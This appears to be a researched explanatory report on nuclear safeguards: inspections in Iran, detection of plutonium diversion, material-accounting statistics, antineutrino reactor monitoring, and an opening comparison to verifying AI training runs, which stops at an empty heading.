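For the bombed sites, the IAEA has had to rely on commercial satellite images and public information. Images can show a damaged building or a new road, but not how enriched the uranium in a tunnel is. In February 2026 the IAEA reported regular vehicle traffic around the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60%. It had also seen activity at Natanz and Fordow. It could not establish the purpose of the activity at any of the three sites. It had asked to check the uranium in the tunnels, but no inspection had taken place.

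Inspectors regained some access to undamaged sites for a while. They returned to the Bushehr power plant in August 2025. In September, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister signed an agreement in Cairo on procedures for inspecting all declared sites, including those that had been bombed. Iran ended the agreement on 20 November, the day the IAEA's board passed a resolution demanding regular reports on Iran's uranium and centrifuges. Even so, by late February 2026 inspectors had visited every undamaged facility at least once, except for a power plant in early construction that held no nuclear material. They had not entered any of the damaged facilities.

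In September 2025, earlier UN Security Council resolutions requiring Iran to suspend all enrichment came back into effect under the "snapback" procedure. Iran rejects the procedure as void. The IAEA is supposed to verify the suspension but cannot do so without entering the plants.

Inspections stopped again when the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. The agency's inspectors visited Bushehr in early June but learned little about the main questions, because none of the uranium enriched to 60% had come from there and they still had no access to any of Iran's enrichment plants.

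### The memorandum and the current position

In mid-June 2026 the United States and Iran reached a 14-point memorandum of understanding to end the war. AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026), relying on US officials who had read out a draft, reported that it required Iran at minimum to dilute its enriched uranium. The Jerusalem Post's *Regime's uranium to be diluted in Iran, with IAEA supervision, MoU establishes* described a leaked text under which the dilution would take place inside Iran under IAEA supervision. Inspectors would have to find the cylinders and measure their contents before they could supervise the dilution properly, so the memorandum could have settled much of the uncertainty about the stock.

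The two sides soon described the inspections differently. On 23 June, AFP's *Iran Bars UN Nuclear Inspectors From Bombed Nuclear Sites* (2026) reported that Tehran had rejected access to the facilities hit in the conflict. A day later, Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) quoted Grossi as saying that inspections would go ahead and that the agency was working on the arrangements.

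Inspections did not go ahead at the bombed sites. In August, Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, made them conditional on an approved protocol for inspections under wartime conditions, according to state broadcaster Press TV (*Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established*, 2026). In September, the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council, the first such referral in 20 years (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*).

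In its newest report on Iran, a confidential one dated 13 November 2026, the IAEA says it cannot conclude that Iran has not diverted declared nuclear material from peaceful use. The agency lacks the evidence to reach that conclusion, but it has not accused Iran of diverting the uranium. It had warned Iran in January that it would be unable to reach the usual conclusion without reports and access. According to Hürriyet Daily News, the agency also suggested "incremental steps" that might allow inspectors to return gradually.

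The same report singles out the Isfahan enrichment plant. The agency does not know exactly where it is, what condition it is in or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Diplomats believe the plant is in the tunnel network at Isfahan, and Grossi said in March that a significant amount of Iran's most highly enriched uranium was probably in those tunnels too. If the diplomats and Grossi are right, centrifuges and material for them to enrich could be in the same complex, though Iran has told the agency that the plant was attacked.

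At the board's meeting the following week, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that Bushehr was the only place the agency had inspected in the previous quarter. The four governments also cited Grossi's view that no technical obstacle was keeping inspectors out of the damaged plants. Eslami replied on 29 November, ruling out inspections at sites under attack or threat as long as the IAEA refuses to condemn the strikes (Press TV, *Iran’s nuclear chief*, 2026).

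## How would plutonium diverted from power reactors be noticed?

Every uranium-fueled reactor makes plutonium, so finding it at a power plant such as Bushehr doesn't prove that the operator is seeking a weapon. To use the plutonium in a weapon, the operator would have to remove the spent fuel and reprocess it. Inspectors therefore check that all the fuel is still there and that it spent a normal length of time in the reactor.

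### How burnup changes the plutonium

Neutrons in a running reactor also strike the plutonium-239 it has made. Most of these hits split the nucleus, but in about a third of them, according to the World Nuclear Association, an industry body, the nucleus captures the neutron and becomes plutonium-240. Further captures produce plutonium-241 and plutonium-242. The National Academy of Sciences explains that these heavier isotopes build up the longer the fuel stays in the reactor.

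Burnup, the energy drawn from each tonne of fuel, indicates how far this process has gone. It is usually measured in gigawatt-days per tonne (GWd/t). A gigawatt-day is the heat that a one-gigawatt source gives off in a day.

Weapons designers want as little Pu-240 as possible, because it often splits spontaneously and releases neutrons. These can start the chain reaction too early, making the explosion weaker and less predictable. By the US definition, weapons-grade plutonium contains no more than 7% Pu-240 and reactor-grade plutonium contains 19% or more, with "fuel-grade" in between. The Australian Safeguards and Non-Proliferation Office's *Plutonium Isotopics*, a paper from the late 1990s, gives typical figures for four kinds of reactor:

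| Reactor type | Burnup at which Pu-240 reaches 7% (GWd/t) | Normal burnup (GWd/t) | Pu-240 at normal burnup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressurized water | 4.8 | 33.0 | 24.1% |
| Pressurized heavy water, such as CANDU | 1.6 | 7.5 | 26.9% |
| RBMK (Soviet graphite design) | 2.0 | 20.0 | 33.7% |
| Gas-cooled graphite | 1.0 | 3.6 | 18.1% |

If fuel in a pressurized water reactor took three years to reach 33 GWd/t at steady power, it would pass the 7% mark after about five months. An operator who removed it then would give up 85% of the energy it could have produced. That makes little commercial sense, so an unusually short fuel cycle is a warning sign.

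Early discharge can also have an innocent cause. In the early 1970s, leaking fuel rods led the operator of the American reactor Dresden-2 to discharge its entire first core, which held a few hundred kilograms of plutonium that was 89–95% Pu-239. First cores generally come out early anyway, at a burnup of about 14 GWd/t in a pressurized water reactor. The Australian paper estimated that about 120 light water reactors, the common type that uses ordinary water as coolant, contained start-up fuel or had unloaded fuel after only a year. They made up three quarters of the light water reactors under safeguards. But very little of their plutonium was close to weapons-grade. In October 1996, only about 60 kg of the 157 tonnes in spent light water fuel under safeguards came from fuel with a burnup of 5 GWd/t or less, though that is still more than seven significant quantities.

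### Refueling with the reactor on or off

The operator of a light water reactor must shut it down and open the vessel to refuel it. The plant produces no electricity while it is shut down, so an extra shutdown is expensive and hard to hide. Inspectors can concentrate on the periods when the vessel is open, and the IAEA has portable cameras for watching an open core.

CANDU reactors, a Canadian design, take in fresh fuel and discharge used fuel while running, so an operator could push some fuel through quickly without losing any electricity. According to the Australian paper, reactors built to make plutonium for weapons use the same arrangement for this reason. CANDU fuel also comes in short bundles, much smaller than light water reactor fuel assemblies, so there are far more items to track.

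Inspectors can't watch every fuel change at such a plant, so they rely on instruments. The IAEA's *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* (2011) describes a core discharge monitor that continuously measures neutrons and gamma rays near the reactor face and registers irradiated fuel as it comes out. A second set of detectors, on the route to the storage pond, counts the bundles and records which way they are moving. A third set monitors openings that fuel should never pass through. Inspectors compare these records with the operator's declarations. The core discharge monitor can also track the reactor's power, which antineutrino detectors might one day do from outside the building.

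### The dispute over reactor-grade plutonium

The World Nuclear Association calls reactor-grade plutonium "entirely unsuitable for use in a bomb" because of the neutrons from Pu-240. If that were true, inspectors could largely ignore normal spent fuel and look only for fuel removed early.

The US Department of Energy's *Reactor-Grade and Weapons-Grade Plutonium in Nuclear Explosives* (1997) concludes instead that virtually any mix of plutonium isotopes can be used in a weapon, though some are less convenient. It argues that reactor-grade plutonium makes a weapon harder to design, build and handle, but not much less effective. Reactor-grade plutonium makes premature ignition more likely, but this is already a problem with weapons-grade plutonium.

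Supporters of this position often cite an American nuclear test. *What Was the Pu-240 Content of the Plutonium* (Jones, 2013) recounts that the United States successfully tested a weapon made with reactor-grade plutonium in 1962 and declassified this fact in 1977. The government later added that the yield was below 20 kilotons, but it has never published the plutonium's composition, and in 1962 "reactor-grade" meant anything above 7% Pu-240. The Australian paper mentions suggestions that the material was fuel-grade by today's definition, and probably near the weapons-grade end. If so, the test provides little evidence about plutonium with 24% Pu-240.

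The same paper points out that the United States tried to avoid using even fuel-grade plutonium as it was. It diluted fuel-grade plutonium with purer material, picked out the weapons-grade plutonium in some fuel assemblies, and researched isotope separation. This is good evidence that a state with a choice prefers purer plutonium, but not of what a state would do if its only plutonium were in spent power-reactor fuel. The Department of Energy thinks such a state might well use that plutonium. Jones (2018), in *Reactor Grade Plutonium and Nuclear Weapons*, likewise rejects a sharp line between usable and unusable plutonium.

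The department's judgment on whether a bomb is possible deserves more weight than the World Nuclear Association's, because the department runs the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, while the association represents an industry with an interest in the answer. The IAEA also takes the cautious view, applying the same 8 kg significant quantity to all plutonium containing less than 80% Pu-238.

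The Australian authors accept this rule but want stricter checks on plutonium from low-burnup fuel. Such fuel is less radioactive, so a secret plant for processing it would need less shielding and be harder to find. They propose a one-month detection goal for this fuel instead of the usual three months for irradiated fuel. They also want states to promise never to separate this plutonium on its own.

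### Counting fuel

As long as the fuel stays intact, inspectors can count it as numbered items. A light water fuel assembly is a frame of long, thin rods that workers move as one unit. About two spent assemblies from a pressurized water reactor contain one significant quantity of plutonium, according to Lyman (2005) in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*. Inspectors compare the number of assemblies present with the operator's records, and the two should match exactly. According to the US Department of Energy's *Material unaccounted for*, any difference at a site that handles only countable items points to a problem that should be investigated.

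A simple count would not detect a dummy assembly, so inspectors also check that the objects in a storage pond are spent fuel. They can often do this by sight. Gamma rays from the fuel knock electrons loose in the water, and the electrons that move faster than light does in water give off a faint glow called Cherenkov radiation. An inspector stands on a bridge above the pond and looks straight down at the fuel through a viewer sensitive to ultraviolet light. The glow is brightest right beside the rods. As the bridge moves along a row, the inspector calls out whether each position holds spent fuel, something else or nothing, and a colleague checks the answers against the operator's list.

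The glow is weakest from fuel that has cooled for many years or has a low burnup, and low-burnup fuel is also the most attractive to a bomb-maker. The IAEA has a more sensitive digital viewer for such cases, but *The International Atomic Energy Agency's Experience Verifying Spent Fuel* (Orton, Parise and colleagues, 2017) reports that inspectors had not used it often because it was bulky and had few uses. World Nuclear News' *Robot developed to assist verification of used fuel* (2023) describes a floating robot that can cross a pond on its own and check each assembly. If the water is too cloudy or the glow too faint, inspectors can lower a detector to look for gamma rays from caesium-137, a fission product.

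Taking only some of an assembly's rods is harder to detect than taking the whole assembly. A diverter who removed half the rods from each of four assemblies would get as much plutonium as from two whole ones, and the number of assemblies in the pond wouldn't change. To check, inspectors can have the operator's crane lift an assembly between the prongs of a fork-shaped detector, which measures its neutrons and gamma rays. A large loss of rods should weaken both signals.

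The ratio between the signals also helps inspectors check how long the fuel was in the reactor. Most of the neutrons come from curium, which forms only after a nucleus has captured several neutrons, so fuel removed early emits few neutrons. Finding one or two missing rods requires a cross-sectional image of the fuel assembly, much like a medical scan. In 2011 the IAEA was testing gamma-ray tomography to produce such images.

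Cameras and seals reduce how often inspectors have to repeat these measurements. Storage ponds suit cameras because few routine activities there look like the removal of fuel. The IAEA sets its cameras to photograph any item at least twice while it is being moved, which shows its direction. Once the operator loads old fuel into a dry cask, inspectors can no longer see it, so they seal the cask and may record a radiation profile of its contents. If the seal breaks, they can scan the cask again and compare the two profiles.

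### What changes when the fuel dissolves

At a reprocessing plant, workers chop up the fuel and dissolve it in acid, so no assemblies are left to count. The dissolved plutonium moves through tanks and pipes. Some sticks to equipment, some stays on the chopped metal cladding, and some goes out with the liquid waste.

Even the amount of plutonium arriving at the plant is uncertain. Nobody has measured it directly, so the plant relies on an estimate based on the fuel's history in the reactor. Staff make the first good measurement when the dissolved fuel reaches an accountancy tank, where they determine the solution's volume and plutonium concentration. The gap between the estimate and this measurement is called the shipper-receiver difference.

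From then on, inspectors rely on a material balance, as they do at an enrichment plant. The material unaccounted for (MUF) is

MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg, ships 7,900 kg including waste, and finds 570 kg at the end. Its MUF is 30 kg, or nearly four significant quantities. If measurement error is 1% of the 8 tonnes handled, the uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. If that 80 kg is one standard error, a plant that had lost nothing would show a shortfall of 30 kg or more in about 35% of years.

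One significant quantity is 0.1% of what this plant handles and a tenth of the measurement error. Inspectors trying to total the computing in a large data center would have a similar difficulty.

### Choosing the alarm threshold

The IAEA could raise an alarm whenever the MUF exceeded 8 kg, but an honest plant of this size would then have a 46% chance of setting off a false alarm each year, and inspectors would have to investigate every one. A higher threshold avoids false accusations at the cost of missing larger thefts. These are the choices for the 8-tonne plant, assuming that its errors follow a normal distribution:

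| Alarm if MUF exceeds | Chance of a false alarm in a year | Chance of detecting an 8 kg loss | Chance of detecting an 80 kg loss | Loss detected with 95% probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 kg | 46% | 50% | 82% | 140 kg |
| 80 kg | 16% | 18% | 50% | 212 kg |
| 132 kg | 5% | 6% | 26% | 263 kg |
| 186 kg | 1% | 1.3% | 9% | 318 kg |

With a 5% false-alarm rate, the test is hardly more likely to raise an alarm when one bomb's worth of plutonium has been stolen than when none has. The chance of detection reaches 95% only when the loss is 263 kg, or nearly 33 significant quantities. This is 3.29 times the standard error, because the alarm threshold must be 1.645 standard errors above zero to limit false alarms to 5%, and the loss must exceed that threshold by another 1.645 to limit misses to 5%.

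Lyman reports that the physicist Marvin Miller made the same calculation in 1990 for Rokkasho, a large reprocessing plant in Japan, and got 246 kg. By then the IAEA had adopted a relaxed target based on what its measurements could detect, which it later stopped using. Some observers saw dropping the target as a move toward stricter standards, but Lyman suspects it also hid how poorly accounting performed. As of 2001, the IAEA still expected a 1% error at reprocessing plants, as in 1990.

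Checking the balance more often would help detect sudden thefts. The 8-tonne plant handles about 154 kg a week, so a 1% measurement error is 1.5 kg. By the same formula, a weekly balance would have a 95% chance of detecting a loss of about 5 kg. But Lyman notes that emptying, cleaning and measuring a large plant takes about a week. Frequent balances therefore depend on estimates of the plutonium still in the equipment, which add their own errors. A thief could also take 154 grams a week, a tenth of the weekly error, and have 8 kg after a year. Inspectors could detect a long run of small shortfalls if the errors were random, but a badly calibrated instrument makes the same error every week.

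### Discrepancies at real plants

British figures show how large ordinary errors can be. According to Hansard (1994), the UK parliamentary record, the annual plutonium accounts at the Sellafield reprocessing site between 1982 and 1989 ranged from an apparent loss of 1.5 kg to an apparent gain of 9.1 kg, with gains in five of the seven years. A reprocessing plant can't create plutonium, so the gains must have come from errors in measurement or estimation. When the site later reported nearly 30 kg missing, the authorities called it "within international standards", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Plant Can’t Account for 66 Pounds of Plutonium*.

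In January 2003, Dawn reported that Japan's plant at Tokai had extracted 6,890 kg of plutonium since 1977, 206 kg less than the estimate for the fuel it had processed. The shortfall was about 3%, or more than 25 significant quantities. A few months later, Japan said that 12 kg of this was on the cladding, 106 kg had gone into liquid waste and 29 kg had decayed into americium, leaving 59 kg unexplained. Lyman doubts that anyone could know these amounts so precisely, since plutonium in waste and cladding is particularly hard to measure. None of this is evidence of theft, but even after the revision, the accounts alone couldn't rule it out.

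In 2005, plutonium went missing from the accounts of THORP, another reprocessing plant at Sellafield. A pipe leading into one of its accountancy tanks had begun to leak before 28 August 2004, probably because the tank's swaying fatigued the metal, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Culture clubbed*. The pipe broke completely in January 2005. A camera inspection found the leak on 20 April, after 83,000 liters of dissolved fuel had collected on the floor of a shielded cell. Engineering X's *Towards a simpler and safer nuclear sector* puts the contents at 22 tonnes of uranium and 160 kg of plutonium (20 significant quantities). Lyman gives an earlier plutonium estimate of 190 kg.

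The first warning came in March 2005, when the plant's safeguards staff noticed an abnormal shipper-receiver difference, a gap between the amount of material recorded as sent and the amount recorded as received. Several of the safety instruments were malfunctioning at the time. The US Department of Energy's *Significant Radioactive Leak at Sellafield due to Operational Complacency* (2005) also blames the operators for failing to monitor the plant's indicators. The accounting detected the leak, but only after more than six months, even though nobody was trying to hide the loss. The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of plutonium in irradiated material within three months.

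In 2001 the operator and Euratom described the plant's near-real-time accounting as fully operational. After the leak, the operator stated in its own review that the accounting system was not designed to track material that quickly. Lyman found no indication that Euratom, which had independent access to data from the plant, detected the loss any sooner.

### Watching the exits

The plutonium at THORP never left the building. It was in a sealed cell behind thick shielding, and a thief would have had to get it through the walls or out of a door. Containment and surveillance can therefore make up for some of the weakness in the accounts. Inspectors who can't tell whether 8 kg is missing from 8 tonnes may still be able to establish that nobody carried plutonium out by any plausible route. The IAEA relies more on these measures at large plants, where its goals are hard to meet through accounting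 alone. On routes where the material is hard to reach and remeasure, it often uses two devices that work on different principles, so that one fault or trick won't defeat both.

Inside the plant, pressure sensors in the tanks continuously measure the volume and density of the solution. Software compares the pattern of filling, mixing and emptying with the declared process and alerts inspectors to anything unexpected. In areas that handle plutonium powder, 142 neutron detectors can show when the amount in the equipment changes. Inspectors also use a laser scanner to check for new piping in the shielded cells. An operator who drew off solution would therefore have to avoid detection by the tank sensors as well as get the plutonium past the monitored exits.

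A surveillance failure is harder to recover from at a reprocessing plant than at a fuel pond. Inspectors can recount the assemblies in a pond after a camera fails. They can also take a new inventory at a reprocessing plant, but it will have the same large measurement error, so they may never be able to show that nothing left during the gap.

The safeguards also depend heavily on the operator. The designers of the system at Rokkasho considered full cooperation between Japan, the operator and the IAEA the most important factor in its success. To save money, the IAEA agreed to share the operator's on-site laboratory instead of having its own, which Lyman criticizes because it creates opportunities for tampering. Lyman had seen no report claiming that the Rokkasho system could meet the IAEA's detection goals. Japan has repeatedly postponed the plant's completion, as nuclear-news' *Japan aims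 to increase its reliance on nuclear power, but headwinds remain* (2026) reports, so the system has yet to be tested in full commercial operation.

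## What can antineutrino detectors add to reactor inspections?

A running reactor emits antineutrinos, subatomic particles that pass through steel and concrete almost unhindered. Their number and energy depend on the reactor's power and on which isotopes are splitting inside it. Measuring them gives inspectors evidence that depends much less on the operator than a reprocessing plant's accounts do. The Soviet physicists A. Borovoi and L. Mikaelyan proposed monitoring reactors this way in 1978. Several detectors have since worked at real reactors, but the IAEA does not use them in routine inspections.

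### Where the signal comes from

When a heavy nucleus splits, the fragments have too many neutrons to be stable. They undergo beta decay, in which a neutron becomes a proton and the nucleus emits an electron and an antineutrino. Each fragment decays about three times on average, so one fission leads to roughly six antineutrinos, as Bernstein, Bowden and colleagues (2019) explain in *Neutrino Detectors as Tools for Nuclear Security*, a review of the field. Most of the decays happen within a minute, so the rate of antineutrino emission closely follows the reactor's power.

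Antineutrinos have no electric charge and interact with matter only through the weak nuclear force, so nearly all of them pass through any practical shield, and through detectors too. *Experimental Results from an Antineutrino Detector for Cooperative Monitoring of Nuclear Reactors*, by Bowden, Bernstein and colleagues, gives figures for a spot 24.5 m from a reactor core at the San Onofre power station in California. About 10<sup>17</sup> antineutrinos crossed each square meter there every second, but only about 3,800 a day would interact in a detector holding 0.64 tonnes of liquid.

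Most detectors look for a reaction called inverse beta decay, in which an antineutrino strikes a proton (a hydrogen nucleus) and turns it into a neutron and a positron, the antimatter counterpart of an electron. The positron produces a flash of light immediately. The neutron produces a second flash when another nucleus captures it, typically tens of microseconds later. Designers add gadolinium or lithium to speed up the capture and make its flash easier to identify. The detector accepts only pairs of flashes close together in time, which excludes most natural radioactivity. Cosmic rays are harder to exclude because they create fast neutrons that can produce a similar pair of flashes.

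The number of antineutrinos a detector counts per day is

*N* = *c* × *ε* × *M* × *P* × (1 + *k*) / *L*²

where *P* is the reactor's thermal power, *M* the mass of the detector's target material, *ε* the fraction of interactions it registers, *L* the distance to the core and *c* a constant. Moving a detector from 25 m to 100 m cuts the count to one sixteenth. The remaining term, *k*, is the effect of the fuel. It starts at zero and falls to about −0.1 over a fuel cycle at a typical pressurized water reactor.

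The count falls because plutonium builds up in the fuel and supplies a growing share of the power. Plutonium-239 splits into a different mix of fragments than uranium-235 does, and their decays release fewer high-energy antineutrinos. Inverse beta decay needs at least 1.8 million electronvolts (MeV), so a larger share of plutonium's antineutrinos have too little energy to be detected. Per fission, uranium-235 gives about 50% more detectable antineutrinos than plutonium-239.

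A 5% drop in the count could therefore mean either that the operator has reduced the power or that more of the power is coming from plutonium. Inspectors can tell which from independent power readings or from the antineutrinos' energies. Reducing the power lowers the count by the same proportion at all energies, whereas a shift to plutonium lowers it most at high energies. But comparing counts at different energies requires detecting many more antineutrinos, which takes a larger or more efficient detector.

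### Tests at real reactors

In the 1980s, Soviet researchers used an antineutrino detector to track a reactor's power and fuel at Rovno, in what is now Ukraine. Later groups have tried to make detectors simpler or to run them above ground. The masses below are for the target material alone, without shielding.

| Detector | Target mass | Distance from core | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Onofre | 0.64 t | 24.5 m | Shutdown detected within 5 hours; relative power measured to 3% in 7 days; fuel change tracked over 18 months |
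| PROSPECT | About 4 t | 7–9 m | 61,029 antineutrino events in 96 days of reactor operation |
| Angra | 1 t | 25 m | Difference between reactor on and off, using 30 days of data for each |
| ROADSTR | 0.06 t | 25 m (assumed) | On/off change predicted to be detectable in 3–4 days |

The San Onofre detector was beneath the walls of the containment building, in a concrete gallery that workers needed to enter only every two or three years. It ran for months without anyone touching it and sent its results out by modem. Bernstein, Bowden and colleagues (2008), in *Monitoring the Thermal Power of Nuclear Reactors*, found that random variation in the counts was the main limit on its precision. They expected it to register about 407 antineutrinos a day, or some 2,850 a week. The weekly count has a random error of about 1.9%, and subtracting the background raises that error, so 3% is close to the best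 precision such a detector could reach in a week.

Changes in the fuel took far longer to detect. In *Observation of the Isotopic Evolution of Pressurized Water Reactor Fuel* (2008), Bowden, Bernstein and colleagues predicted that the antineutrino count would fall by about 0.5% a month and jump by about 10% after refueling. They combined the data into 30-day readings and observed the long-term change over 18 months that included a refueling. This confirmed that a simple detector can track changes in the fuel as a whole if its sensitivity stays constant and inspectors know the reactor's power.

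The gallery was 10 m underground, which cut the flux of muons, the main cosmic-ray particles at that depth, by a factor of seven. Many sites have no underground space like this. PROSPECT, a physics experiment at a research reactor in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, showed that a detector can work with almost nothing overhead. Its liquid was divided into 154 segments to locate each flash, and antineutrinos made up about half of the events that passed its selection. *Reactor Antineutrino Directionality Measurement with the PROSPECT-I Detector* (Andriamirado, Balantekin and colleagues, 2024) reports an average of about 640 antineutrinos a day, enough that a shutdown should be obvious within hours. But liquid seeped into the housings of the light sensors and disabled some of them.

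The detector at Brazil's Angra plant uses water, which is cheap and doesn't burn. It stands on the surface because plant safety rules require it. Kemp, Albuquerque and colleagues (2024), in *From Safeguards Application to Fundamental Physics*, compared a month with the reactor off with two separate months with it on, and found a clear excess of events in both reactor-on months. This is good evidence that the detector responds to the reactor, but a month is a long time to wait to detect a shutdown. Staff shortages later interrupted data collection, and the team suspected that the water had become less transparent. The *Latin American HECAP Physics Briefing Book 2025* (2026) still lists cosmic-ray background as a challenge there.

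Newer prototypes use solid plastic, which can't leak and is easier to move. One of them, the 80 kg miniCHANDLER, fits in a road-legal trailer and can start taking data within hours of arrival. It detected antineutrinos over several months beside a 2,900-megawatt power reactor.

ROADSTR is smaller still. In *A prototype reactor-antineutrino detector based on 6Li-doped pulse-shaping-discriminating plastic scintillator*, Benevides Rodrigues, Bernard and colleagues (2025) measured the detector's background for 43 days and simulated the signal it would receive from a reactor of the same power. Their basic selection left 63 simulated antineutrinos and 673 background events a day, while a stricter one left 52 and 356. The predicted detection time of three to four days is based on these figures, so it is weaker evidence than a test beside a reactor. The team plans a version about five times larger.

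### A modeled diversion at Arak

*Antineutrino monitoring for the Iranian heavy water reactor* (Christensen, Huber and colleagues, 2014) simulated a diversion at Arak, an Iranian reactor that was not yet operating. The reactor was designed to run at 40 megawatts on natural uranium and could have made about 10 kg of weapons-usable plutonium a year. The scenario drew on North Korea, which repeatedly denied inspectors access between 1992 and 1994. The amount of plutonium North Korea had made by then is still unresolved.

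In the simulation, the reactor runs for 270 days under full inspection. By then its fuel contains 8 kg of plutonium (one significant quantity), about 93% of it Pu-239. The reactor shuts down and inspectors lose access. When they return, the core is closed and the reactor is running at full power again. Iran has either left the old fuel in place or replaced it with fresh uranium and kept the plutonium. The power is the same in both cases, and the record from the inspectors' seals and cameras now has a gap.

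The antineutrinos would differ, because a fresh core gets most of its power from U-235 and so produces more counts above about 4 MeV. The researchers assumed a detector of 10–15 tonnes in a shipping container against the outside wall, 17.5 m from the center of the core. They calculated that, at 90% confidence, it would detect a complete change of fuel in about seven days and could detect a partial change that removed as little as 1.9 kg of plutonium with 90 days of data. This would meet the IAEA's three-month goal for irradiated fuel, and the amount is well below 8 kg.

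A 90% confidence level means a false-alarm rate of about 10%, ten times the 1% the IAEA often uses for material accounts. Because statistical evidence grows in proportion to observation time, cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% would take about two and a half weeks instead of one week, which would still be fast enough to be useful.

The bigger uncertainty is whether anyone could build the detector. San Onofre's reactor was 85 times as powerful as Arak's, which is why the simulated detector has to be so large. The study also assumes that the detector could reject enough background to work above ground. In the closest real test, the French Nucifer detector used 0.8 tonnes of liquid to track the power of a 70-megawatt research reactor. It was inside the reactor building, only 7 m from the core, and background events still outnumbered antineutrinos four to one.

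The researchers also considered what would happen if the reactor stayed off. Some fission products keep decaying for years, so fuel left in the core would continue to emit a few detectable antineutrinos. If measurements began within a month of the shutdown, the detector could confirm within another 30 days that the fuel was still there. *First Measurement of Neutrino Emissions from Spent Nuclear Fuel* (2025) has since reported that Double Chooz, a physics experiment at a French power station, detected this faint emission.

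The method works less well at commercial power reactors, where one significant quantity is a tiny part of the total. A detector measures the average over the whole core, which may contain around 200 fuel assemblies. Two spent assemblies hold enough plutonium for a bomb. If refueling a third or more of the core raises the count by only about 10%, swapping two assemblies would change it by a few tenths of a percent. Nieto, Hayes and colleagues concluded in *Detection of Antineutrinos for Non-Proliferation* that such a diversion would be very difficult to detect. An inspector counting assemblies could easily notice it.

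### Why the IAEA has not adopted them

Supporters emphasize that the verifier can own the detector, keep it outside the containment building and read it continuously without interrupting the plant's operation. Christensen's group also sees it as a way to recover after a gap in inspections, when other ways of reconstructing the fuel's history would be slow and intrusive. Bernstein and colleagues conclude in their review that detectors could meet the IAEA's quantity and timing goals at research reactors and small modular reactors.

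Even researchers in the field mostly expect detectors to supplement existing safeguards. Kneale and Li (2024), in *Summary of the 16th Applied Antineutrino Physics Workshop 2023*, report that a Georgia Tech group found detectors "would perform best as a complementary safeguard", whatever the type of reactor. The main reason is that inspectors already have simpler tools. Akindele, Bowden and colleagues (2021), in *Nu Tools*, interviewed 41 experts, including safeguards inspectors and reactor operators, and found that the safeguards community saw no specific role for antineutrinos at the vast majority of reactors under IAEA safeguards. Counting, seals and cameras are already enough there. At the few research reactors where the agency monitors power, it can measure the flow and temperature of the cooling water.

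The detectors are also expensive. A demonstration model costs about $1–5 million, while the IAEA spends around $100,000 on equipment per reactor site over five years. To pay for itself, a detector would have to replace existing equipment and save inspectors many trips. Neutrino physicists and nuclear engineers wrote the study, and several of them had worked on these detectors, including Bowden at San Onofre and Huber on the Arak simulation. They had good reason to look for uses, which makes their negative finding more convincing.

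Antineutrino detectors also can't do much to expose secret reactors. The signal weakens with the square of the distance, but the cosmic-ray background does not, so a distant detector has to be huge and deep underground. Bowden, Link and Wang (2022), in *Report of the Topical Group on Neutrino Applications for Snowmass 2021*, put the practical range of a water detector of about 50,000 tonnes at 20–35 km for finding a 50-megawatt reactor within a year. Other reactors make the search harder. Duvall, Crow and colleagues (2024), in *Directional Response of Several Geometries for Reactor-Neutrino Detectors*, note that a reactor this size would be nearly impossible to pick out if it supplied only about 1% of the reactor power within range. Antineutrino detectors can't find secret enrichment plants, because enrichment produces no antineutrinos.

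Antineutrino detectors are most promising at reactors where inspectors can't rely on counting fuel items. Some advanced designs use liquid fuel or very large numbers of small fuel elements, so measuring the whole core would give inspectors information they couldn't easily get otherwise. Akindele and colleagues also found interest in using detectors under future nuclear agreements, particularly where a state would object to more intrusive checks. However, safeguards agencies would normally expect a full-scale prototype to work under realistic conditions before planning to use a detector, and ROADSTR's developers are still working toward that.

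An operator can't forge the antineutrino signal, but it is a total for the whole core and gives little detail, so it is most useful for checking the operator's more detailed records. Bowden and colleagues argued from the San Onofre data that declarations about fuel and power would have to match both the slow fall in the count during each cycle and the jump after refueling. To falsify the records, an operator would need to invent a history that produced nearly the same count as the real one. Inventing one is easy if two assemblies are missing and much harder if the whole core is. A verifier's power meter at a data center would similarly be better at exposing large falsifications than small ones.

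## Why is a frontier training run harder to tell apart from other work?

Nuclear inspectors can rely on physical differences between forbidden and permitted material, such as the enrichment level of uranium or the mix of isotopes in plutonium. Training, unlike inference, changes the model's weights, but this alters only the contents of the chips' memory. An inspector who can't read that memory has to work out the type of work from how the chips behave.

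### One training step

Developers train language models to predict text, which they divide into short pieces called tokens. In the forward pass, the chips run a batch of tokens through the model to get its predictions. This takes about two operations per weight per token, one multiplication and one addition.

In the backward pass, the chips start from the errors in the predictions and work back through the model's layers. For each layer they calculate how the error depends on the layer's weights, and also how it depends on the layer's inputs, so that they can continue to the layer before. Each calculation takes about as much computing as the forward pass, which makes the backward pass about twice as expensive. The total for a training run is therefore roughly

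*C* = 6 × *N* × *D*

where *C* is the number of operations, *N* the number of weights used for each token and *D* the number of tokens.

The backward pass produces a gradient, which has one number per weight and shows how changing that weight would affect the error. In a large run, many copies of the model each process part of the batch on their own group of chips. The groups then average their gradients to keep the copies identical. A program called the optimizer uses the averaged gradient to adjust every weight.

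For a model with 100 billion weights and a batch of 10 million tokens, one step looks like this:

| Part of the step | Approximate operations | Also part of inference? |
|---|---|---|
| Forward pass | 2 × 10<sup>18</sup> | Yes |
| Backward pass | 4 × 10<sup>18</sup> | No |
| Sharing gradients | Few, but each copy has about 200 GB to share | No |
| Optimizer update | 10<sup>12</sup> | No |

The optimizer update is the only part of a training step that changes the weights, but it accounts for less than a millionth of the arithmetic. If 10,000 chips of a type common in 2024 ran at 35% of their peak speed, each step would take a little under two seconds. At that rate, training this model on 15 trillion tokens would take about a month. It would require 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations.

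### Traces in the hardware

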